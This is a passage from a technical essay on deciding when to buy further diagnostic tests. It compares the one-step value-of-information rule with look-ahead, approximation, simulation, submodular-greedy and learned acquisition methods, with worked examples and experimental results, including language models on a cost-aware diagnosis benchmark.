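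The program that Gorry and Barnett published in 1968 used this rule because the full calculation was out of reach. Gorry (1967), in *A System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, the thesis in which he developed the program, estimated that a decision tree for twenty yes-or-no tests would have almost a million decision points at a depth of five tests. (That is the figure for ten tests. For twenty, his formula gives about 60 million.)

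The user gave the program a list of diseases with their prior probabilities, the probability of each sign in each disease, the cost of each test, and the loss from each possible misdiagnosis. The user then entered the patient's first signs, and the program applied Bayes' rule. For each test, it added the test's cost to the expected loss from diagnosing after the result. The program suggested the test with the lowest total if that total was below the expected loss from diagnosing at once. Otherwise it gave its diagnosis. The user could reject the suggested test and take the second-best one (Gorry, 1967, *Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*). The program could also look more than one test ahead, but in the experiments below it looked only one ahead.

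Gorry tried the program on real cases of two kinds, and compared its diagnoses with those it gave when it had every available result:

| | Bone tumours | Congenital heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Possible diagnoses | 9 | 35 |
| Cases | 12 | 9 |
| Tests per case, using everything available | 30 | 33 |
| Tests per case, including the first signs, with the one-step rule | 16.7 | 12.8 |
| Correct diagnoses using everything available | 10 | 3 |
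| Correct diagnoses with the one-step rule | 10 | 3 |

The program reached the same diagnosis with about half the tests or fewer. Gorry's list of bone tumour cases implies an average nearer 15 than 16.7. The program diagnosed heart disease poorly and did no better with all 33 tests, so the choice of tests was not the main problem. But in one heart case, it gave the correct disease a probability of less than 1 percent when it stopped testing, compared with 20 percent with all the results. Gorry also conceded that using fewer tests mattered little for bone tumours, because a single X-ray shows most of the signs.

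To save computing time, Gorry tried setting aside any test that was not worth its cost at one step, and reconsidering it only when no other test was worthwhile. In the heart cases this cut the average number of decision points examined from 350 to 208, but the program ordered 7 further tests per case instead of 5.8. It also misdiagnosed a bone tumour it had previously diagnosed correctly. The result of one test can make another worth its cost, so the physician has to recalculate every remaining test's value after each result.

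### Why the rule never tests when it should stop

Let U(h) be the expected payoff of the best action when the physician has the results h. Under the one-step rule, she runs a test t with cost c only if

Σ P(r | h) × U(h and r) − c > U(h)

where r is a result of t. The left side is the expected payoff of a strategy she could actually follow: run t, then act. If the inequality holds, this strategy is better than stopping at once, so stopping at once cannot be best.

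The physician may go on to run more tests, but this cannot undo the gain. Let W(h) be her expected payoff from following the rule to the end. If she stops at h, then W(h) = U(h). If she runs t, then

W(h) = Σ P(r | h) × W(h and r) − c ≥ Σ P(r | h) × U(h and r) − c > U(h)

The first inequality holds because W is at least U after every result of t. This can be shown by working backwards from the points where no tests are left, at which W = U. Following the rule therefore never has a lower expected payoff than acting at once. Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich state the same result, and point out that a strategy built by this rule needs no later pruning to remove tests that are not worth their cost.

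The proof assumes that the physician uses the right probabilities. Suppose B always repeats the result of A, but she believes the two tests' errors are independent. At p = 0.30 she will pay for B after every positive result on A and learn nothing from B.

### Stopping too soon

At p = 0.15, neither A nor B is worth its cost as the last test before acting, so a physician using the one-step rule orders no tests. She misses the 3.62 she could gain by running A and then running B if A is positive.

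With A and B, the rule makes this mistake at priors from 0.10 to 0.22 and from 0.78 to 0.90, about a quarter of all possible priors. The loss is greatest just outside the range in which a single test has a positive net value, and patients with almost the same probability of illness can receive very different care there. Just below p = 0.22, the physician orders nothing, although the best sequence is worth 8.3. Just above it, she runs A, follows a positive result with B, and gains the full 8.3.

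The rule can also stop too soon when the tests are substitutes. A and B are substitutes at p = 0.30, where each has a gross value of 10. If each cost 10.5, neither would be worth running as the last test. But running A, and B only after a positive result, would have an ENVI of

16.4 − 10.5 − 0.38 × 10.5 = 1.9

This works because the physician pays for B only in the 38 percent of patients for whom it is worth 16.8. A negative interaction between two tests therefore does not by itself justify stopping.

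Gorry saw this weakness in his own program. In one experiment, he set the loss from missing one type of bone tumour at a hundred times the loss from missing any other. The program diagnosed that type in all seven simulated patients, after fewer than three further tests on average. For one of these patients, it had put the probability of another type at 0.91. It is reasonable to be cautious about a very serious disease, but the program also stopped looking for evidence against it. Gorry explained that it was hard to find any single test likely to change the expected loss much, and that the program did not consider sequences of tests.

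### Starting with the wrong test

Suppose the physician has test A and two readings that identify the disease with certainty when compared but are worthless separately, like the pressures on either side of the valve. Each reading costs 2. At p = 0.50, A has an ENVI of 28 and each reading has an ENVI of −2, so under the one-step rule she runs A. The probability of illness is then 0.80 or 0.20. The two readings together would still be worth 20 − 4 = 16, but each is still worthless alone, so she stops with 28. Skipping A and taking both readings would have gained her 50 − 4 = 46.

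Starting with the test that has the highest ENVI can also be a mistake with ordinary tests, though the loss may be small. Suppose that p = 0.30 and that tests A, B and R cost 2 each and have independent errors given disease status. R has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. Its ENVI is 5.5, while A and B each have an ENVI of 8, so the physician starts with A. If A is positive, R is worth more than B (22.6 against 16.8), so she runs R and follows its result. This strategy has an ENVI of 15.84.

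The physician would do better to start with R. If R is negative, she should stop, since R misses only one ill patient in twenty. If R is positive, she should run A and treat if A is positive. If A is negative, she should run B and treat if B is positive. This strategy has a gross value of 19.8 and an expected testing cost of 3.44, so its ENVI is 16.36. R is the better first test because A and B can correct its false positives. The one-step calculation for R leaves out this benefit because it assumes that the physician will treat everyone who tests positive on R.

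With three tests like A, the rule does almost as well as possible. At p = 0.30, its ENVI is 14.92, compared with 14.96 for the best strategy. At p = 0.25, it produces the best strategy.

### Buying tests from a ranked list

A still simpler method is to calculate each test's ENVI once, rank the tests, and order all those with a positive ENVI, or as many as the budget allows. The physician doesn't recalculate after each result, so she orders tests that have become redundant, as B is after A at p = 0.50.

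With A, B and R at p = 0.30, the separate ENVIs on the list sum to 21.5, but ordering all three tests is worth only 19.8 − 6 = 13.8. That is about 2 less than following the one-step rule is worth, even though that rule starts with the wrong test.

Buying from a list can also be much worse than not testing. Suppose ten laboratories offer exact copies of test A, errors included. At p = 0.30 each copy has an ENVI of 8, so the physician orders all ten. Together they have the gross value of one test but the cost of ten, so their combined ENVI is 10 − 20 = −10. If she knew they were copies, she would follow the one-step rule by running one and stopping.

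### The rule against a fuller search

Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich compared the one-step rule with methods that search through complete strategies, and with other quick methods. They used records of patients who had already had every test. Each method learned a strategy from two-thirds of the patients, and Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich measured the total cost of tests and misdiagnoses when they applied it to the rest. They repeated this for 20 random divisions of each data set and five levels of misdiagnosis cost, and compared the seven methods in pairs:

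| Data set | Patients | Tests | Place of the one-step rule among seven methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disorders | 345 | 5 | Neither first nor last |
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | First |
| Heart disease, Cleveland | 297 | 13 | Last |
| Breast cancer | 683 | 9 | Last |
| Heart disease, SPECT scans | 267 | 22 | First |

The one-step rule can beat a full search through complete strategies when the probabilities have to be estimated. If the probabilities were known, the full search could not lose. Here the methods had to estimate them from a few hundred patients, and a full search is more likely to find a strategy that exploits chance patterns in the data. In one run, the full search kept improving its strategy for the patients it had learned from, but after 350 rounds the strategy was getting worse for new patients. The one-step rule considers fewer strategies, which probably reduces this overfitting.

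The most reliable method was a full search that ignored possible improvements too small to distinguish from chance. It was the only method with more wins than losses on all five data sets. Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich recommend the one-step rule when such a search would take too long, but even their slowest search took less than 1,000 seconds. A method that chose tests by information gained per dollar and ignored the cost of misdiagnosis did badly on every data set.

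Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich's choice of misdiagnosis costs favored the one-step rule. They set the costs so that, before any tests, calling a patient healthy and calling them sick had equal expected costs. Every patient therefore started exactly on the treatment threshold, where a single test is most likely to be worth its cost. In the running example, the rule stops too soon only for patients well away from the threshold, and this experiment included no such patients at the first step.

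### When people stop buying information

In *Psychological Models of Deferred Decision Making*, Busemeyer and Rapoport (1988) studied how people decide when to stop testing. In their first two experiments, nine Purdue University students played physicians. Each imaginary patient had one of two equally likely diseases, and each test pointed to the right disease 65 percent of the time. The students could buy as many tests as they liked before diagnosing a patient, and each student diagnosed 1,125 patients per experiment. In one version of the task, a test cost a quarter of a cent and a wrong diagnosis cost 25 cents.

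The best strategy in this version is to keep testing until the results for one disease outnumber those for the other by four. Tests and mistakes then cost an average of about 4.8 cents per patient. Someone using the one-step rule would buy one test and stop, which costs an average of 9.0 cents. They would stop because a second result can at most bring the probability back to one half, where both diagnoses are equally good, so a second test has no value if it is the last.

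In this version, the students bought seven or more tests for at least 47 percent of patients. Busemeyer and Rapoport found that the most promising model of the students' behavior was a rule under which a person stops when the expected loss from a wrong diagnosis is no greater than the total price of all the tests bought so far plus the next one. They call this rule "myopic", but it differs from the one-step rule, which is commonly given the same name.

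A person following that rule would need a lead of five to stop after 5 tests, but only four after 8 tests, three after 13, and two after 22. Earlier experiments found the same tendency to demand less evidence as the number of tests grew. Some people even stopped late in a sequence when the results were evenly balanced, and they did so just as often when counters tracked the results for them. This is a mistake if the only cost is the price of the tests, because money already spent is gone whatever the person does next. It could be reasonable if each further test also tries the person's patience more than the last.

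### Physicians and language models with a price list

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested physicians and language models on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The diagnostician saw a short summary of each case and had to ask for every further finding. A visit cost $300, and tests cost what a large US health system charged in 2023. On the 56 most recent cases, 21 generalist physicians, who could not use search engines or other outside help, were right 19.9 percent of the time and spent an average of $2,963 per case. On all 304 cases, OpenAI's model o3 was right 78.6 percent of the time but spent an average of $7,850. Nori and colleagues observed that o3 ordered tests that were reasonable given the likely diagnoses, rather than those that reduced uncertainty most per dollar. They then had o3 play a panel of five doctors,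 one of whom argued for cheaper tests. One version of this panel was right 79.9 percent of the time at $2,397 per case, and another was right 85.5 percent of the time at $7,184. The second version spent about $85,000 more than the first for each additional correct diagnosis. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much a correct diagnosis would improve treatment, which the study did not measure. It also could not count false alarms, because none of the patients was healthy.

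Newer systems also show that higher spending does not always bring better diagnoses. On 100 hard cases in *MedAction* (2026), a model trained to order tests over several rounds was right 70 percent of the time at $1,011 per case, compared with 62 percent at $1,162 for OpenAI's o3-mini. Before this training, the same model spent less, $841 per case, but was right only 46 percent of the time. *SCOPE-AD* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease and milder impairment that spent an average of $50 per patient. It scored 77.7 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. ACTMED, an earlier system that weighs the value of each test against its cost, scored 68.4 and spent about $3,150.

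## Looking several tests ahead

A physician who worries that the one-step rule will stop too soon can look two tests ahead, or three. Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani (2025), in *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies*, write this limited look-ahead as the same recursion that works backwards through a decision tree, except that the physician has to act after at most k more tests. (Active feature acquisition is computer scientists' name for choosing costly measurements case by case.)

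The one-step rule uses k = 1, and working backwards through the whole tree uses k equal to the number of tests. For any k in between, the physician runs the test that looks best, sees the result, and repeats the calculation with the same k.

### Why a fixed look-ahead can fail

For the patient at p = 0.05, tests A, B and C together have a gross value of 1.80, although no single test or pair has any. Suppose that each test costs 0.5. Looking one or two tests ahead, the physician finds nothing worth paying for and stops. If she runs the three tests in sequence and stops at the first negative, she expects to pay

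0.5 × (1 + 0.23 + 0.07) = 0.65

because 23 percent of patients need the second test and 7 percent need the third. The sequence has an ENVI of 1.15, and she has to look three tests ahead to find it.

Weaker tests need a longer look-ahead. If each test had a sensitivity and specificity of only 0.6, this patient would need eight positives in a row to cross the threshold. But each extra step adds a lot of work. With ten yes-or-no tests, there are 5,760 possible sequences of three tests and their results, and 967,680 sequences of five.

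As with the one-step rule, and for the same reason, the physician never tests when she should stop. Her mistakes are to stop too soon or to start with the wrong test.

### Treating many results as one sum

*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 1991) gives a quick way to estimate the value of a large panel of tests. The method applies when there is one yes-or-no disease, there are two possible actions, and the tests' errors are independent given whether the patient has the disease. An exact calculation has to cover every combination of results, and twenty yes-or-no tests have 1,048,576 combinations. The approximation needs only the average and spread of the total evidence from the tests.

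Twenty tests, each with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, are available for the patient at p = 0.30. Each is worthless alone, because one positive result raises the probability of illness only to 0.39.

1. Turn each result into a weight of evidence, the logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the odds of illness. A positive result has a weight of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 and a negative one has a weight of −0.405. Multiplying odds is the same as adding weights.
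2. Find the total weight that would justify treatment. This is the logarithm of the threshold odds minus the logarithm of the prior odds, or 0 − ln(3/7) = 0.85.
3. Find the mean and variance of the total. In an ill patient each test has a mean weight of 0.081 and a variance of 0.158, so twenty tests have a mean of 1.62 and a variance of 3.16. In a well patient the mean is −1.62 and the variance is the same.
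4. Assume that the total follows a normal distribution, which the central limit theorem justifies when there are many tests. The chance of exceeding 0.85 is then 0.669 in an ill patient and 0.082 in a well one.
5. Use these two numbers as the sensitivity and false-positive rate of a single large test. The gross value is 30 × 0.669 − 70 × 0.082 = 14.3.

The exact answer is 13.9. The approximation is much worse when there are only a few tests, but the exact sum is then easy to compute. For A and B at p = 0.05, the approximation gives a gross value of 0.9, although the pair is worth nothing.

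Heckerman and colleagues used this calculation to extend the one-step rule. If any test has a positive ENVI, the physician runs the best one. If none does, she ranks the tests by ENVI and calculates the net value of the first two as a panel, then the first three, and so on. If any panel has a positive net value, she runs the top-ranked test and starts again with the new probability. This requires at most one calculation per test instead of one for every possible set.

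In the example at p = 0.05, the panel of three has a net value of 1.80 − 1.50 = 0.30, so the physician correctly starts with A. If each test cost 1 instead of 0.5, the panel would have a net value of −1.20 and she would stop, even though the sequence would be worth 1.80 − 1.30 = 0.50. This error occurs because the method counts the cost of all three tests for every patient. And when some test has a positive ENVI, the physician follows the one-step rule, so she can still start with the wrong test.

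The 1991 paper includes no trial of the method and ends with the hope that somebody will compare it with the one-step rule. The three researchers later worked through one case, a lymph-node biopsy, in which a single expensive operation lets a pathologist examine many features of the tissue. They put the probability of malignant disease at 0.10, the benefit of treating it at $500,000, the loss from treating benign disease at $100,000, and the cost of the biopsy at $30,000. The most useful single feature was worth $25,000, so the biopsy was not worth doing under the one-step rule. Eight features together were worth about $44,000 by the approximation, or $14,000 after subtracting the cost of the biopsy. The exact net value was $12,000. The researchers had estimated the probabilities from only 48 patients and conceded that this way of valuing outcomes was unsuitable for real medical decisions,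 so the case shows only that the method can correct the one-step rule.

The method suits a biopsy because nearly all of the cost comes before the first result. Once the operation is done, the physician has little reason to stop after one feature, so valuing the features together as a panel is a good approximation.

### Simulating the whole sequence

Sometimes each reading has its own cost and dozens of weak readings are available. Kamar and Horvitz (2013), in *Light at the End of the Tunnel*, dealt with this case by simulation. Their main example was Galaxy Zoo, a project in which more than 100,000 volunteers sorted photographs of galaxies into six classes. For each galaxy, a computer has to decide whether to pay for another vote or settle on an answer. Their method has four steps:

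1. Simulate a run of votes to the very end without stopping, drawing each vote from a statistical model of how people vote.
2. At the end, draw a "true" answer from the probabilities that all of those votes imply.
3. Go back along the run. At each point, check whether the answer that looked best then matches the true one.
4. After many runs, work backwards. At each point, compare the average payoff of stopping with the average payoff of continuing, minus the cost of the vote.

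Each run provides evidence about every possible stopping point. General-purpose simulation methods concentrate first on the next few steps and need far more runs to find value that appears only after thirty votes.

Kamar and Horvitz tried the method on 1,000 galaxies averaging 44 votes each, with a reward of one dollar for each correct classification. A model using only the photographs was already about 88 percent accurate, and with all the votes it was about 98 percent accurate. No single vote could change the first guess, so the one-step rule bought none. At a price of 0.01 cents a vote, rules that looked 11 or 16 votes ahead also stopped too soon for many galaxies, as did two general-purpose simulation methods, even with extra computing time. The new method was as accurate as collecting every vote but bought only 54 percent of them.

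At that price the saving is small. Forty-four votes cost less than half a cent, and the extra accuracy is worth about ten cents, so somebody who bought every vote would lose only about 0.2 cents per galaxy. Choosing when to stop matters more when votes are expensive. Kamar and Horvitz also tested the method on invented data about computer face recognition, and the method's advantage over the other simulation methods grew with the price of an observation. But they had designed these data so that later observations were more informative than earlier ones, and a short look-ahead misses the value of those later observations.

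The method needs a good model of future readings and enough simulation runs. For the patient at p = 0.05, all of the value comes from the roughly 33 in every 1,000 simulated patients who would have three positive results. An estimate from 1,000 runs would typically be wrong by about 0.6, half of the sequence's ENVI. Also, only one kind of evidence was available in the experiments. Kamar and Horvitz suggest how to extend the method to a choice among different tests, but did not try it.

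### When greedy choice has a guarantee

None of these methods guarantees a result close to the best possible. Such guarantees exist for submodular functions, meaning that a test never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one contained in it. Chen and Waggoner used this diminishing-returns condition to define substitutes.

A greedy physician picks the test that adds the most value, then the test that adds the most to the first, and so on until she has k tests. In 1978 Nemhauser and colleagues proved that if the value of a set is submodular and never falls when the set grows, a set of k items chosen this way is worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, as much as the best set of k items. Golovin and Krause (2010) restate the result in *Adaptive Submodularity*.

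For the proof, suppose the greedy panel so far is worth V and the best panel is worth V*. Adding all k tests of the best panel would raise V to at least V*. By diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least V* − V, so one of them would close at least 1/k of the gap. The greedy choice closes at least as much. After k choices the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of V*, which is 25 percent for two tests and approaches 1/e, or 37 percent, for many. Feige proved in 1998 that no fast method can guarantee more than 63 percent of V* in general unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

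The guarantee applies only to gross value. If the best panel has a gross value of 10 and costs 8, its net value is 2. A panel that costs the same but has 63 percent of that gross value has a net value of −1.7.

The value of tests for a decision is not submodular, because at p = 0.15 test B adds nothing alone but adds 6.2 to test A. Krause and Guestrin (2009), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove the point with a different case. Someone can label an item as one of two equally likely types or leave it unlabelled. A correct label earns 1, a wrong one loses 3, and no label earns 0. Each of two independent observations is right three-quarters of the time. After one observation, labelling has an expected payoff of 3/4 − 3 × 1/4 = 0, the same as not labelling, so the observation is worthless. With two observations, the person labels only when they agree and earns 9/16 − 3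 × 1/16 = 3/8 on average. Krause and Guestrin explain that it can take several observations to justify a change of action.

Without submodularity, greedy choice can fail completely. At p = 0.05, tests A, B and C each add no value at first, and neither does a coin toss, so a greedy physician choosing a panel of three has no reason to prefer the tests to the coin.

### Reducing uncertainty instead of valuing the decision

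A common way around this problem is to choose tests by how much they reduce entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty in bits. Chen and Waggoner's result for the logarithmic scoring rule means that this reduction is submodular if the tests' errors are independent given the disease. The expected reduction from adding test B equals the uncertainty about B's result given the results so far, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the physician also knew whether the patient was ill. On average, further results cannot raise the first quantity, and they leave the second unchanged because the errors are independent.

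Krause and Guestrin's earlier paper, *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2005), shows that the independence matters by giving a counterexample that works like the two staircase switches.

For the three tests at p = 0.05, entropy and decision value behave in opposite ways:

| Test added | Reduction in entropy, in bits | Increase in gross value |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.056 | 0 |
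| Second | 0.050 | 0 |
| Third | 0.040 | 1.80 |

Two tests provide 73 percent of the information that three provide, but none of the value. Guaranteeing 63 percent of the information therefore does not guarantee any of the value.

Ranking single tests by entropy reduction can also give a different order from ranking them by gross value. At p = 0.30, test R (sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.70) provides 0.297 bits and test A provides 0.236, but A has the higher gross value, 10 against 7.5. Choosing by entropy is therefore wrong if the physician can run only one test. But if A, B and R are all available at a cost of 2 each, R is the right test to start with, and the one-step rule does not select it. Entropy reduction partly reflects how a test prepares for later ones, which helps explain why it is often used as a substitute for looking ahead.

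A physician can't use entropy to decide when to stop testing. At p = 0.50, B still provides information after A but has no value, so she would waste money if she kept testing to reduce uncertainty. She can use entropy to pick tests to consider, and then calculate the resulting plan's ENVI from the actual payoffs.

### Exact plans for readings in a chain

Krause and Guestrin found a large class of problems that a computer can solve exactly and quickly. In these problems the unknown quantities form a chain, and each is related to the rest only through its neighbours. The temperature of a room over a day is roughly such a chain, because once we know the temperature at noon, the morning's readings add no information about the afternoon.

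A reading at noon therefore splits the day into two parts that the computer can plan separately. It finds the best readings for short stretches of the day, then uses these results to find the best readings for longer stretches. For n possible times and a budget of k readings, this takes roughly k × n³/6 calculations. Choosing 12 of 24 hourly readings takes about 28,000 calculations, whereas checking every possible set of 12 would mean evaluating about 2.7 million sets. A similar method finds the best sequential plan, in which the result of each reading can determine when to take the next. Both methods work for decision value as well as entropy, and neither requires submodularity.

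In an experiment with temperature records from an office building, the exact methods reduced expected uncertainty by several percent more than the greedy method when the budget covered less than about half of the possible readings. With larger budgets, the greedy set was almost the same as the best fixed set. The difference was larger in a DNA study, where the task was to locate the edges of certain regions by asking an expert about individual positions. After six questions, the exact method's average error rate was 25 percent lower than the greedy method's.

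Tests for a disease all depend on the same hidden condition, so they form a star rather than a chain. They can also be wrong, whereas readings in Krause and Guestrin's chains reveal the quantity itself without error. Krause and Guestrin prove that, for star-shaped problems, calculating the decision value of a given set of tests is as hard as counting the solutions to a logical puzzle. Choosing the best set or the best sequential plan is at least as hard. For somewhat more general networks, which include two chains that influence each other, choosing the best set belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are even harder.

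They also prove that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee an estimate within any fixed percentage of the true value. Such a method would have to distinguish a value of zero from a very small positive one, which would be enough to solve the puzzle. A simulation can still estimate the value to within, say, half a point, which is usually all that a physician needs. The proof also uses a hidden condition whose number of possible states grows with the problem, so it doesn't rule out good approximations for a single yes-or-no disease.

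Krause and Guestrin settled for scheduling several related sensors by improving one sensor's schedule at a time while holding the others fixed. They tried this on three light sensors that helped control a building's lamps and blinds. One reading per sensor per day gave results close to those of ten, and they estimated that the sensors' batteries could last three times as long without a significant loss.

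### Guarantees for tests done in sequence

The 63 percent guarantee applies to a panel chosen in advance. Golovin and Krause extended it to sequences under a stricter condition called adaptive submodularity, which requires that the expected gain from a test never rise as results come in, whatever those results are. If this holds, and no test ever has a negative expected gain, a greedy physician who runs k tests in sequence achieves at least 63 percent of what the best sequential plan with k tests achieves. If she runs twice as many tests, she achieves at least 86 percent of what that k-test plan achieves. The guarantee weakens if her probabilities are wrong. For example, it falls to 39 percent if her estimates of the gains are off by a factor of up to two.

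The condition requires diminishing returns after every possible result, not only on average. At p = 0.30, A and B are substitutes, and B's expected value falls from 10 to an average of 6.4 once the physician has A's result. But after a positive result on A, B is worth 16.8, which violates the condition. Entropy reduction violates it too. At p = 0.05, B provides 0.056 bits alone and 0.165 bits after a positive A, so the greedy guarantee for entropy does not extend to sequences.

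The condition does hold for finding a fault with tests that never err, if the mechanic measures progress by the total probability of the causes she has ruled out. In the carburettor example, a test that separates the air leak and idle speed from the jet and pump rules out 33 percent of the probability on average. A test that separates the leak and jet from the other two rules out 47 percent. If the two tests cost the same, greedy choice starts with the second, which also saves more time.

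Golovin and Krause prove a much weaker guarantee for reaching a fixed goal, such as ruling out every cause but one, at the lowest expected cost. Under somewhat stronger conditions, the expected cost of greedy choice is at most (ln(Q/η) + 1)² times the lowest possible, where Q is the score needed to reach the goal and η is the smallest amount by which a lower score can fall short of it. If Q is 100 times η, the bound is about 31 times the lowest cost. An earlier version of the theorem had no square, which would have made the bound about 5.6 times the lowest cost, but Nan and Saligrama found a flaw in the proof in 2017. Golovin and Krause leave open whether the earlier bound is true.

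When adaptive submodularity fails, even weak guarantees can be impossible. Golovin and Krause construct treasure hunts in which a single reading gives no information about the treasure's location, but a group of readings together does. Under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no fast method for such problems can guarantee much more than the best plan's value divided by the number of possible readings.

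### Learning to look ahead from complete records

Many recent methods learn a testing strategy from past cases in which every measurement was recorded. The survey by Aronsson and colleagues describes much of this work as heuristic, without formal guarantees. It has also been hard to tell which methods are best, which Schütz, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AFABench*, attributed to the lack of a standard set of problems. They built one that covers both one-step methods and methods that look further ahead.

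In *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients*, Aronsson and Chehreghani (2026) train a neural network to choose each measurement by considering the whole remaining sequence. Because the training records are complete, the program can try any choice and look up what the measurement would have shown. Neural networks learn through small adjustments, but a choice between two tests is all-or-nothing. The program therefore makes whole choices when it simulates a case, but treats them as fractional when it calculates how to adjust the network. It can then credit an early choice for what later measurements achieve.

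Aronsson and Chehreghani compared their method with seven others on 12 data sets. Scores combine predictive performance over a range of testing costs, and higher is better. When the methods could spend more on some cases than on others, the average scores were:

| Method | Four synthetic data sets | Eight real data sets | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aronsson and Chehreghani's | 0.894 | 0.705 | 0.768 |
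| GSMRL, the best of the other methods that look ahead | 0.895 | 0.687 | 0.756 |
| GDFS, the best of the one-step methods | 0.664 | 0.682 | 0.676 |

Looking ahead made a large difference on the synthetic data, which the researchers chose because some measurements there are useful only in combination with later ones. For example, one measurement may give no information about the answer but show which of the others is relevant. On the real data, the gain over the best one-step method was only 0.023, and with a fixed budget for every case it was 0.003. Three other methods that look ahead scored between 0.623 and 0.628 on the real data, below all three one-step methods. Overfitting may be one reason, as in Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich's comparison.

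The gain from looking ahead can also depend on the budget. In *BRiG-AFA* (2026), a method that looks ahead was less accurate than a one-step method on a particle-physics data set when the budget was two or four measurements, and more accurate when it was eight or sixteen.

Being able to spend more on difficult cases often mattered more than the choice of method. On one synthetic data set, Aronsson and Chehreghani's method was 94.5 percent accurate at an average cost of 4.61 per case, but 86.5 percent accurate with a fixed limit of 5 per case. A physician who orders tests one at a time rather than as a panel benefits in the same way, by stopping early in easy cases.

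These scores measure how well a program predicts, and they usually weight all mistakes in a given class equally. A hospital would have to replace them with the payoffs of its own decisions before interpreting the differences as ENVI.

### Choosing a method

Exact calculation is possible more often than you would expect from the number of strategies. With fifteen different yes-or-no tests, each of which may be positive, negative or not yet done, there are about 14 million sets of results, which a computer can work through. If the tests are repeats of the same kind with independent errors, only the numbers of positives and negatives matter, so 100 tests give only 5,151 combinations.

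| Problem | Suitable method | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 15 tests, or many repeats of one test | Work backwards exactly | Errors in the probabilities, especially in how the tests' errors are related |
| One costly procedure that gives many results | Normal approximation | Too few results, or results that depend on each other |
| A long series of weak readings, each with its own cost | Simulation to the end of the series | Too few runs, or a poor model of later readings |
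| Exact readings of quantities that form a chain, such as a day's temperatures | Krause and Guestrin's exact method | Other links between the quantities |
| One fault and many overlapping tests that never err | Greedy choice by probability ruled out per unit of cost | Tests that sometimes miss the fault |
| Many measurements and thousands of complete records | A learned strategy, compared with a one-step method on new cases | Too little data to learn from |

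A physician with twenty ordinary tests and no large set of records may find that none of these fits. She can still use the one-step rule if, before stopping, she also values a few small groups of tests as sequences, starting with tests that could confirm one another and readings that are informative only when compared.
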